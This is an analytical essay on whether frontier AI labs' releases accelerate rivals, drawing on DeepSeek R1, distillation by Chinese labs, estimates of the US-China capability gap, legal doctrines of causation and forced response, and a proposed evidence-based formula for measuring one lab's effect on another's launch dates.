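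DeepSeek's most lasting effect may have been on American opinion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" almost two years later.

### Few launches, close together

R1 is an unusually good case for these tests because OpenAI published a schedule for its next model three days before R1's release. Most companies say nothing until the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the date moved, and this was true of GPT-5.2.

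Rival launches also come close together. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1, but also three weeks after o3-mini and a week after Grok 3. If Anthropic hurried, any of the three could be the reason, and so could o1, which had by then been winning over customers for months.

There are too few launches to establish statistically whether rivals' releases bring them forward. Suppose that launch dates typically vary by eight weeks either way for other reasons, and that a rival's release brings them forward by two weeks on average. Measuring that average to within about a week would take 64 launches, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Five labs that each launch four major models a year would take more than three years to produce that many, and by then the labs, their staff and their products would have changed so much that averaging the launches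 would make little sense. A careful outsider can often show that a claim is false, or that it is true of one decision and not another, but should expect to remain undecided about many of the rest.

### Influence that nobody claims

DeepSeek never said that an American company forced it to build R1, yet it might not have built language models at all without OpenAI. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source familiar with the company says that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never launched. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been looking for something important to do and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT showed him that language models could work and persuaded him that they were a good bet. It didn't threaten DeepSeek, which had no chatbot to defend. This is one anonymous recollection, but it describes an influence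 that comparing launch dates would not reveal.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because once one runner has broken a record, others realise they can too. A lab that knows a method works can put its researchers onto it instead of hedging across several. Another of Epoch AI's examples is stronger because it concerns a dated release. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

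The other route is copying, mainly by distillation. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) cited a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a later Anthropic report found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. American labs use a great deal of expensive trial and error to teach their models to reason, and a lab that trains on those models' answers can skip much of it.

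In a December 2026 article, ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. It lists several advantages besides distillation. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for far less money, use efficiency tricks that others have already proven, and read about promising methods in blog posts. It can also benefit from secrets stolen by spies.

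A lab can benefit from another lab's release without being provoked by it. For example, lab C's managers might never think of lab A as a rival or change a launch date because of it. When A releases a better model, C's engineers could still train on its answers and make C's next model better than it would otherwise have been. C would benefit just as much if A were not a competitor. C has no reason to disclose the copying, since it breaks A's terms of service and C's investors are paying for original work.

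The leader, on the other hand, may want to emphasize copying. Anthropic has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, so it gains from a high estimate of the damage. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that they owe their progress to distillation. As with claims of being forced, the size of the effect can't be determined from either side's account alone.

### How far behind China would be on its own

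The main estimate in ChinaTalk's article is that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't follow American work.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It calls this a backward-looking gap. The gap measures how long ago the leader reached the laggard's current score, and it doesn't forecast when the laggard will catch up.

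The second figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that, going by past experience, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It also estimates, partly from experiments in distilling R1, that copying lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. 80,000 Hours, which relies on the same work, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's author suspects that Chinese labs gain slightly more than this in total from following, because distillation is only one of the ways they do it.

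The weakest figure is the four-fold gain. Epoch AI thinks the patchy evidence "weakly" suggests a several-fold gain. A two-fold gain would make copying worth about three months, and an eight-fold gain nearly ten. The gains also depend on the test. When researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the savings were several-fold on a set of graduate-level science questions but hundreds of times larger or more on some mathematics problems. Small models kept much less of R1's ability than large ones. These experiments also copied an open model whose full reasoning anyone could read, whereas American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning.

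Chinese labs may be better at using the chips they have, which could explain part of the difference without copying. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI finds this convincing, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and usually have their pick of researchers. But DeepSeek invented techniques that save a lot of computing, and if such techniques account for two or three of the missing months, copying accounts for fewer of them. If American labs use a larger share of their chips to serve customers than Chinese labs do, their advantage in chips for research is also smaller than 16-fold.

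The headline also leaves out an adjustment that the author believes in, and the two methods agree only without it. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so the author would add about two months to the American lead for models still kept in-house, making the gap eight or nine months. If copying still makes up 6.5 months, Chinese labs on their own would be about 15 months behind, which is more than the 13 months that the difference in chips predicts. If the 13 months are right, copying makes up only four or five.

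Other measures of the gap also differ. NDTV reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University declared in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7%. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. This matches ChinaTalk's ratio, but he is working with similar evidence, so the agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

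Doubling the gap wouldn't mean that Chinese labs moved at half the speed, because two countries whose computing power grows at the same rate can advance equally fast, with the one that has less a fixed number of months behind. By ChinaTalk's figures, following American work has put Chinese models about half a year ahead of where they would otherwise be. That half-year comes from years of American releases, papers and ideas. Nobody has worked out how much any one launch contributed, and it may be close to nothing, since a Chinese lab that couldn't copy Claude could have copied ChatGPT.

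The estimate also sets aside American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. A broader definition would count them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage in the "US-derived" part of Chinese progress, and defines the "homegrown" part as domestic computing power, talent and data. It argues that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is US-derived.

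ChinaTalk's author concludes from this that if American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. But Chinese labs could still learn from the models already on sale, so the delay would take time to affect them, and it would do little to slow the progress they make on their own.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI hid more of their models' reasoning and stepped up their detection of copying. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If copying matters as much as ChinaTalk claims, the gap should widen over the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it may already be growing to as much as nine months. But the US government tightened its rules on renting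 advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips, so a wider gap could result from either change.

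## Causing a rival's response and being to blame for it

Suppose there is unusually good evidence that lab B moved a launch from June to March because of lab A's release. B's calendar shows the change and the reason for it, and an auditor has confirmed the dates. Under an effect-based definition, A advanced the frontier, since its release made a competitor move about three months faster. Many people would find this unfair to A, because B decided to hurry and dropped a round of testing to do it.

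The complaint has four steps:

1. An effect-based definition charges A's release with B's speed-up.
2. B chose to speed up.
3. The definition therefore moves responsibility for the speed-up from B to A.
4. B then gains by overreacting, because a bigger reaction makes A look worse.

If all four hold, the definition punishes a lab for releasing a product and rewards its rival for being reckless.

### What the definition charges A with

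The definition treats A's release as the cause of B's three months, but it doesn't imply that A is to blame for them. A new bakery on a quiet street may cause the older bakery to start work at four in the morning, and nobody thinks the new one has done anything wrong.

In law, too, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Employers, for instance, are legally responsible for harm that their employees cause. And someone who causes harm is legally responsible only if their conduct is also of a kind that the law treats as unlawful or as a source of liability, such as careless driving or keeping a dangerous animal.

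To blame A, a critic needs more than the three months. The critic could point to a promise, like the one Anthropic's critics believed it had made before Claude 3, or argue that hurried launches endanger the public and that A should have taken this into account. Without one of these, "A advanced the frontier" describes A's influence and is no more a criticism than the remark about the bakery.

B usually did choose to speed up, too. By Olsaretti's standard, a company that launches early to keep its customers has acted voluntarily. But free choices still have causes, and a shop that cuts its prices can reasonably expect customers to choose it freely. B's choice helps A's case only if a free choice somehow breaks the link between A's action and what followed.

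### Free choices that come between a cause and its outcome

The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that a free choice can stop an earlier action from counting as the cause of an outcome. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out their view in three steps. First, a cause must at least be a condition without which the outcome would not have happened, or something close to that. Second, every event has countless such conditions, but only free and informed human actions and freakish coincidences count as causes, and the rest are background. Third, an action stops counting as the cause of an outcome if another free action or freakish event comes between them.

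In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man plants a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of watching the explosion, which kills the guard. The guard would be alive if the man had stayed at home, but under the usual doctrine the man did not legally cause the death.

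The British lawyer Glanville Williams stated the strictest version of the idea in 1989, when he argued that only the last person to choose freely, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the principle in the case of a man who had given a drug user a syringe. The user injected himself and died, and the judges held that the supplier had not caused the death because an informed adult had decided to inject.

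If this principle covers product launches, it would clear A whenever B's managers were sane, informed adults, which would be every time. Releases affect the pace of a race only through rivals' decisions, so if those decisions always broke the causal chain, no release could ever speed anybody up. A's promise not to accelerate the race would also have been empty from the start, since it could only have been a promise about how others would choose to respond.

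According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, a later action breaks the chain only if it meets several conditions. The later actor must have a motive that the earlier one didn't supply, and must be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. Carelessness isn't enough. The stranger at the prison wall had his own reason to relight the fuse, but B hurried because of A, and B's managers were probably careless about safety rather than eager to cause harm. On both counts, B's choice wouldn't break the chain, and A's release would still be a cause of the harm.

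### Reactions that anyone could foresee

English judges have often ignored the test of free choice and asked instead whether the reaction was foreseeable. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a woman who jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's advances, and another who refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds after being stabbed. In the second case especially, the victim's decision was deliberate and informed, but the attacker remained responsible. The article also describes a police officer who fired at a gunman and killed the person he was holding as a shield. The officer was careless enough that the police owed damages, but the gunman was still a cause of the death.

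The article suggests that the drug supplier may have fared better because he put no pressure on the user, who could have left the syringe alone. The woman in the car and the wounded woman had to react somehow, because someone had put them in a situation they couldn't ignore.

B's situation is somewhere between these cases. Nobody attacked it, and it could have kept to its June date. But a company can't ignore a direct competitor's strong release the way a person can leave a syringe on the table. If A launches a product aimed at B's customers, B has to decide what to do about it, even if it decides to wait.

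A would find it harder to argue that its rival's response was unforeseeable than that the rival chose it freely. Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation company Arena, said that people bet on OpenAI following Anthropic's releases and on Anthropic following OpenAI's, which makes it hard for either company to call the other's response unforeseeable.

The size of the reaction also matters. Suppose that A could reasonably have expected B to bring its launch forward by three weeks, but B moved it by three months and cancelled its tests for biological misuse. A can fairly say that it foresaw some haste but not such an extreme reaction. B might reply with the legal rule that an attacker takes his victim as he finds him, so that someone who lightly punches a man with an unusually thin skull is responsible for his death. That rule stops wrongdoers from blaming the people they hurt for being fragile.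 But B's haste endangers its users and the public, not B itself, and they gain nothing if B can shift the blame for its panic to A. A loses this defence if it knew that B panics easily, because the extreme reaction was then foreseeable too.

Foreseeability leaves a lot to judgement, even in court. In a recent English case, a woman threw acid over her former partner, who lived in constant pain for many months and then chose euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal told the trial judge to ask the jury whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack, apparently expecting them to say yes. The jury acquitted her of murder and convicted her of a lesser offence.

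A has a better defence when a rival copies its model than when a rival reacts to competition from A. If lab C trains its next model on the answers of A's model, A has supplied the opportunity, but C acts on its own motive. Hart and Honoré thought that an earlier actor is normally cleared of responsibility when someone else freely chooses to exploit the situation. A company may therefore be less to blame for the progress of a lab that copies its release than for the progress of one that the release frightened into competing, even if the release helped the copier more.

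### Why blaming A need not clear B

Two people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, though people often talk as if whatever responsibility A takes on, B loses. Compensation does work that way. If a victim has lost £100,000 and one wrongdoer pays £60,000, the other owes £40,000. But if two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own, each is as responsible as he would have been had he acted alone.

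The example also causes trouble for a simple effect-based test. Suppose that A releases a model on 1 March and C releases one on 2 March, and either release would have been enough to make B launch early. Without A's release, B would still have launched early because of C's, and vice versa. The but-for test therefore implies that neither release sped B up, which is absurd, since B did launch early in response to its rivals.

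When two fires merge and burn down a house, courts reject the conclusion that neither fire was a cause. Some legal theorists count an event as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome. A's release and B's fear of losing customers were together enough for B's response, even without C's release. B's fear alone wouldn't have been enough, so A's release was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was C's.

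A's responsibility does shrink when its release was not enough on its own to change B's plans. Suppose B's managers would have kept the June date if they had faced only A's release or only a lender's deadline, but moved it to March because they faced both. A is then less responsible because its release contributed less, not because someone else shares the blame. Its responsibility would be just as small if the other pressure had been a tax deadline that nobody set with B in mind.

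The same goes for B. If a colleague keeps a driver talking until he is late, and the driver then speeds through a town and hits a cyclist, the colleague is one reason he was late. But the driver still weighed his appointment against the speed limit and chose to speed, so he is as responsible for his driving as he would be if a failed alarm clock had made him late. B's managers similarly weighed losing customers against skipping tests, and A's part in creating the problem doesn't by itself reduce their responsibility for how they solved it. B's responsibility falls if the shock really overwhelmed their judgement, or if they acted because every alternative was unacceptable. In the latter case, it falls by the same amount whether the pressure came from a rival or a recession.

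B's claim that "We only responded to A" and A's claim that "B chose freely" can both be true, but neither clears the company that makes it. Whether each company is to blame depends on its own conduct. A might deserve no blame if its release did enough good to justify the hurry it could foresee causing, and B might have a good excuse or a justification.

### Whether B gains by overreacting

Once people judge B by its own conduct, blaming A as well no longer reduces B's blame. But B could still gain from overreacting if an accusation against A harms A.

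Suppose A has publicly promised to hold back any release that would speed up a rival by more than two months. B would normally respond to A's next model by moving its own launch from June to May, so A could release the model. But if B persuades A that it would launch in March instead, A has to hold the model back, which means B can block A's releases by threatening to be reckless.

Overreacting would often hurt B, since it would have to release a worse product and risk an embarrassment like Microsoft's with Sydney. But merely saying that it would overreact would do B almost no harm. The complaint is therefore right that an effect-based rule can reward B, but wrong about the main danger, which is letting B's own statements, or its whole reaction however extreme, determine what A is blamed for.

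Courts and tribunals have long faced this problem, because people who use force, cut prices or raise tariffs also say that someone else made them do it.

### Self-defence

When a state justifies using force against another as self-defence, it is claiming that it was forced to respond, though the consequences are much graver than those of a product launch. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, has examined such claims in two cases against the United States.

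In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It argued that it was defending El Salvador and its neighbours, because Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels there. In *Case concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected this justification by twelve votes to three, according to its *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. The court held that supplying weapons to rebels may be unlawful but isn't an armed attack, and so doesn't entitle anyone to respond with force.

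The judges also noted that the United States began its measures in December 1981, months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive, so the measures could hardly have been necessary to stop it. They would not leave the question of necessity to the United States, because the treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, not measures that a government considers necessary.

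The International Court of Justice examined the evidence in more detail in *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003). During the Iran-Iraq War, both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and many neutral ships came under attack. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and three days later attacked two Iranian oil installations. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and four days later the United States destroyed two more oil complexes in an operation that also sank Iranian warships.

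To succeed, the United States had to show that Iran had attacked it and that the attack was serious enough to count as an armed attack. It also had to show that its response was necessary and proportionate and that the platforms were a legitimate military target. It failed at the start, because the Court found insufficient evidence that Iran had fired the missile. The evidence on the mine was better. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had also been laying mines.

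The judges then held that the attacks would not have been justified even if Iran had been responsible. They treated necessity as a strict and objective requirement that leaves the state no discretion. They noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but apparently never about military activity on the platforms, which didn't suggest that anyone saw striking them as necessary. They thought the 1987 attack might have been proportionate, but the 1988 operation was not, because it responded to a mine of uncertain origin that had damaged one ship and killed nobody.

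Under these rules, B's chief executive would have to produce evidence that A's release caused the trouble, and sincerely feeling threatened wouldn't be enough. If B had complained for a year about A's prices and never mentioned A's models, that would count against her. And losing a few customers because of the release couldn't justify cancelling a whole round of safety tests.

The Court was less clear about how strong the evidence had to be. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who voted for the outcome, complained in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) that her colleagues had failed to identify the standard of proof. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* separates this standard from the burden of proof, which is about which side has to meet it. It finds an implicit standard emerging from the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases, but argues that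 a later case between Congo and Uganda left the matter unclear again.

The gap matters for AI companies too. In the earlier invented calculation, B's claim raised the probability that A had provoked it from 30% to about 39%, while a leaked calendar raised it to about 72%. The claim alone would fail even if B only had to show that provocation was more likely than not. The calendar would meet that standard, but not one as strict as the Court seems to have applied in the Gulf case. A strict standard can also hurt a state that really was attacked, because a navy can seldom prove who laid a mine.

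### Meeting a competitor's price

American competition law has a rule for companies that say a rival left them no choice. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts sellers from charging competing customers different prices for the same goods when this harms competition. A seller has a defence if it gave one customer the lower price in good faith to match a competitor's price.

The seller has to prove this. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that it must show facts that would have led a reasonable and prudent person to believe that the lower price would match the competitor's. The company in that case had relied partly on unsupported reports of rivals' discounts from salesmen, brokers and customers. It had also copied a competitor's whole pricing system, and the Court said the defence concerns individual competitive situations rather than a general system of competition. Later decisions let sellers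 respond to rivals across a whole area, but still required an identifiable offer to respond to. A lab that explained an early launch by saying "we're in a race" would have a similar difficulty, because that doesn't identify a specific action by a rival.

The defence lets a seller meet the rival's price but not knowingly go below it. It can still protect a seller that goes lower by honest mistake. In a case that the Supreme Court decided in 1979, the supermarket chain A&P was buying milk in the Chicago area and told its supplier, Borden, that its offer wasn't even in the ballpark. Borden asked for details and got none. Fearing that it would lose one of its best customers, it doubled the saving it had offered and ended up well below the competing bid. The Court accepted that Borden had acted in good faith, since it had reason to believe that it was only meeting the rival's price and had no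 safe way to check.

OpenAI's reported hurry to launch ChatGPT is similar in some ways, since the rumour was about a competitor's product that really existed. A judge applying the American rule would want to know what the rumour said, who passed it on, and whether a prudent manager would have believed that Anthropic was about to release its product.

Borden couldn't have phoned its competitor to check the rival offer. In 1978 the Supreme Court had rejected that solution in a case about plasterboard makers who told each other their prices and said they needed to check whether customers were lying about rival offers. The Court held that good faith didn't generally require such checks, partly because competitors who check each other's prices can easily end up fixing them. Labs that wanted to verify each other's launch plans would face a similar objection.

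Price law also shows how a lab could meet a rival's release without going beyond it. If A launched after four weeks of safety testing, B could claim to be matching A by launching after four weeks of its own, but not after one. OpenAI's clause on rivals is stricter, since it requires the company to stay more protective than the careless developer. The stricter rule makes sense because a shop's customers gain when it matches a competitor's price, while the public bears the risk when a lab matches a competitor's limited testing. The case for tolerating a response that only matches the rival is therefore much weaker for labs.

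### Retaliation in trade

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on settling disputes, a member that thinks another has broken the rules must bring a case before a panel rather than decide the matter itself. If the panel agrees and the other member still doesn't comply, the complaining member may ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to a level equivalent to the harm it has suffered. If the two disagree about the level, arbitrators set it.

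The arbitrators do this by estimating a counterfactual. The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, lost the case over the ban, and kept it in place after the May 1999 deadline for ending it. The arbitrators estimated how much American beef Europeans would have imported if the ban had ended on time, and subtracted actual imports. The United States had asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, and the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. In a dispute over bananas a few months earlier, the United States had asked for $520 million and the arbitrators had allowed $191.4 million.

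These reductions are a good reason not to let the injured party calculate the harm. The United States had won both cases, so its injury was real, but its estimates were 1.7 and 2.7 times the arbitrators' figures. There is no reason to expect B to be more accurate in estimating how far A had pushed it.

China and the United States have since shown what happens when governments skip the procedure. In March 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and within weeks China put tariffs on American goods, saying that the rules allowed it to restore the balance. One panel found in 2022 that the American tariffs broke the rules, and another found in 2023 that China's response did too. The panels didn't divide the fault between the two countries, and China was still at fault even though the United States had acted first. Each country appealed the ruling against it, but the appeals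 body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so neither ruling took effect.

### What the three have in common

The three bodies of law grew up separately and for very different purposes, but their treatment of a forced response is similar.

| | Who has to prove it | What counts as evidence | How far the response may go | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | The state that used force | Proof of an armed attack and of who made it | What is necessary and proportionate to the attack | An international court, if both states have accepted its authority |
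| Meeting a competitor's price | The seller | What a prudent seller would have believed at the time | To the rival's price, and not knowingly below it | The Federal Trade Commission and the courts |
| Trade retaliation | The complaining member, for the violation; the member that objects, for the amount | Trade records and an estimate of lost trade | The level of the harm | Panels and arbitrators |

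Evidence from the time matters most in the first two. Judges compared what the United States said about the platforms before and after it attacked them, and a seller has to show what it knew when it cut the price. Trade arbitrators care much less about what officials believed, because they are measuring lost trade.

The AI companies' clauses follow some of these rules. OpenAI's clause puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax, but lets OpenAI's chief executive decide whether it has met that burden. The equivalent in the trade system would be letting Washington rule on whether the European ban was illegal and then set its own tariffs.

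### Where the rules fail to fit AI

Self-defence and trade retaliation are both responses to a wrong. Iran would have broken international law if it had fired the missile, and the European Union did break its obligations. A lab that releases a good model has usually broken no law or obligation. Price law is the closest match, because it lets a seller respond to a rival's low price even though that price is lawful. But it does so because competition on price is mostly good for people, and the worry about AI is that competition on speed may not be.

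There is also no court to settle these claims. Embedded evaluators could one day check one company's calendar, but showing that company A's release changed the timing of company B's launch requires B's records and perhaps A's, and no outsider has the right to see both. Claims between governments are even harder to settle. The United States walked out of the Nicaragua case at the International Court of Justice before the judges reached the merits, ended its general acceptance of the Court's authority, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply with the judgment.

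Courts are slow as well. The European hormone ban took effect in 1989, and the arbitrators set the level of retaliation ten years later. B has three weeks between A's launch and its own, so it will always act before anyone can rule on whether it should. The law of self-defence has the same problem, so it lets states act first and requires them to justify it afterwards. That could work for AI companies only if somebody had the power to demand a justification.

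The burden of proof is the hardest rule to transfer, because two claims need proof. To excuse its haste, B has to show that A's release caused it. A critic who accuses A of speeding up the race has to show the same thing, usually with less access to B's records. When the evidence is thin, both claims fail. The Oil Platforms case ended similarly, though for different reasons. The United States couldn't justify its attacks, but Iran won no compensation, because the platforms weren't supplying any direct trade in oil with the United States at the time, and the American counterclaim failed too. Two governments can accept such a result, and it would suit two AI labs because both could carry on as before, but the people exposed to a hurried model would have had no part in the case.

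## An effect-based definition that does not rely on rivals' accounts

Outsiders judging lab A's release can't force lab B to reveal when it had planned to launch, but they can decide what evidence to accept. The effect-based definition goes wrong when it relies on B's own account of its plans. Outsiders can avoid this by treating the effect as the difference between the date B launched and the date it would have launched without A's release, and establishing both dates without relying on B's word.

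### The formula

The effect of A's release on B is the date B would have reached a stated milestone without the release, minus the date B actually reached it. A result of 21 means the release led B to reach the milestone 21 days sooner, and a result of −10 means it delayed B by 10 days.

The milestone has to be an event with a date. For B's launch, it could be the first day customers can buy the model. For the training schedule, it could be the day B starts pre-training its next model. For spending, it could be the day B's signed orders for chips and data centres pass a stated total, such as $10 billion.

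Suppose A releases its model on 1 March. B had planned since January to launch on 12 April but launches on 22 March because of A, so the effect on the launch date is 21 days. B signs its next large chip order in May and starts its next training run on 1 September, both on the days it had chosen before A's release, so the effects on spending and training are zero.

These three numbers belong in separate columns. Averaging them gives seven days, which would make it look as if A had sped up B's research slightly, when it hadn't at all. In this example, A changed when the public could use B's current model, and perhaps how well B tested it, but B's next model will exist on the same day it would have otherwise. If A had instead shortened B's training run by 21 days, customers might notice nothing for a year, but B's next model would probably exist three weeks sooner.

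The numbers can also have opposite signs. If B moved researchers off the next model to release the current one sooner, the next training run might start ten days late. When OpenAI declared a code red to speed up work on ChatGPT, it postponed some other projects.

Estimating delays from changes in chip use is also risky, because a large change in how a lab uses its chips can produce a much smaller change in when its models arrive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which also measures pace by the date on which a lab reaches a stated level of capability, models a period in which AI does more and more AI research. A lab that halves the share of its chips devoted to research, from 50% to 25%, takes 22.1 months to get through this period instead of 18. The delay is fairly small because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. These figures describe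 a scenario and aren't forecasts.

"Without A's release" also needs a definition. If A would otherwise have released the same model in April, B might have hurried a month later, but if A would have kept the model for research, B might not have hurried at all. The formula gives different results in these two cases, so anyone using it has to say which one they mean. Some of Claude 3's critics seem to have compared its release with a world in which Anthropic sold only the second-best model.

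The formula also works for triggers other than a release. OpenAI reportedly rushed ChatGPT because of a rumour, and an outsider could substitute the rumour for the release. The formula covers copying too. If lab C trains on the answers of A's model, C's training run may start on the planned day but produce a better model, so the milestone should be the day C first has a model that reaches a stated score.

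Finally, the effect on each rival needs to be estimated separately. If A's release sped up three labs by ten days each, the frontier didn't advance by 30 days. It may not have advanced at all if all three labs were two years behind.

### What happens when B supplies the missing date

B's actual launch date is public, so the result depends on when B would have launched without A's release. If B's chief executive tells reporters that B had meant to wait until 22 June, A's release hastened B's launch by 92 days. If she says that B had always planned to launch on 22 March, the effect is zero. She can say either without penalty. If A has promised not to hasten any rival's launch by more than 30 days, her statement determines whether A broke its promise.

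A can exploit this too. When B is courting investors and denies that A influenced it, A can quote the denial and report an effect of zero, even if B's engineers worked every weekend in March. Over several launches, the two labs might come to deny each other's influence routinely, which would let both report no effect while both sped up.

Averaging the claim and the denial doesn't help. The average of zero and 92 days is 46, but B could raise it to 100 by claiming that it had meant to wait 200 days.

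### Rules for the evidence

An outsider needs evidence about B's plans that B would find hard to fake. Tests such as comparing launches with earlier schedules vary a good deal in how easily B could fake the evidence.

| Evidence | What B would have to do to fake it | What it usually establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The gaps between B's past launches | Launch on different dates for years | A wide range |
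| Contracts and orders that B signed with other companies before A's release | Persuade another company to join a fraud | An earliest or latest date |
| B's launch calendar and its history of changes, checked by an auditor | Alter many records consistently, with staff who might talk | The planned date |
| A date that B announced before A's release | Mislead its own customers, and perhaps lose some | The planned date, if B was specific |
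| What B says after A's release | Nothing beyond saying it | Nothing by itself |

The evidence that is hardest to fake is also the least precise, so the outsider should start at the top of the table and use each row to narrow the range left by the rows above it.

Suppose that B last launched a model on 1 October, and that its previous launches were 170 to 210 days apart. Going by this record, B would have launched its next model between 20 March and 29 April. It launched on 22 March, so A's effect was between −2 and 38 days. Then a company that tests models for B produces a contract, signed in January, that scheduled testing until 5 April. If B would have waited for the testers, the effect was at least 14 days, and the range becomes 14 to 38 days. An auditor who finds in B's calendar that the launch was planned for 12 April can narrow the estimate to 21 days.

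If the calendar had listed 22 June, the auditor would find the date hard to interpret, because B has never left that long a gap. B might have planned an unusually large model, or its managers might have entered a late date so that any launch would look hurried. The auditor should keep the range at 14 to 38 days until B produces evidence from the upper rows, such as a contract for testing in May.

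Claims and denials that B makes after A's release should have no weight. A historian would give them some, since a confession that embarrasses B is normally good evidence. But once people know that a confession raises A's score, it may no longer be against B's interest. An investigator can still use B's remarks as leads, for example to learn which supplier to ask for a copy of a contract.

The outsider should also choose the milestone and the period to examine before looking at the evidence. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) illustrates why. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares share prices after R1 with those after Kimi K3, and admits that the exact boundaries of his periods are somewhat arbitrary. Markets reacted to R1 only some days after its release, but to K3 almost at once.

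Taboga also warns that the falls in share prices can't generally be treated even as upper limits on the effect of the two models. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in the second the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have hidden part of the effect or exaggerated it. Estimates of launch timing have the same problem. If a fault in B's data centre would have delayed its launch until May, A's release might have brought it forward by more than 38 days, and B's past launches wouldn't show it. The range should therefore come with a list of the other events the outsider knows about.

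When the evidence is thin, a critic who accuses A of breaking its promise should have to rely on the lower end of the range. Otherwise B could harm A just by hiding its records, which would widen the range. When deciding whether to release, A should plan for the upper end, because it chose to make the promise and can wait. If the range is 14 to 38 days and the limit is 30, a critic couldn't show that A had broken its promise, but A should have hesitated if it expected that range beforehand.

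### Two releases at once

Suppose that A and C both release models on 1 March, and B launches 30 days early as a result. Either release alone would have had the same effect. The but-for test attributes none of the 30 days to either A or C, because B would still have launched 30 days early if only the other had released. The same happens with the two fires that merged and burned down a house.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, explain that the test fails because it measures only what each fire added when the other was already burning. A cause can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. They propose measuring the contribution with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the result of a joint activity.

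To calculate it, one imagines the releases arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds.

| Imagined order | Days that A adds | Days that C adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 30 | 0 |
| C, then A | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 15 | 15 |

A and C get 15 days each, and the shares add up to the 30 days that B gained.

The order in which causes are removed matters in more realistic calculations too. In Gan's model, labs race because they are competing for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with about 6% under a common rule. Removing the prize accounts for 91% of that gap if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65%, because neither order is correct.

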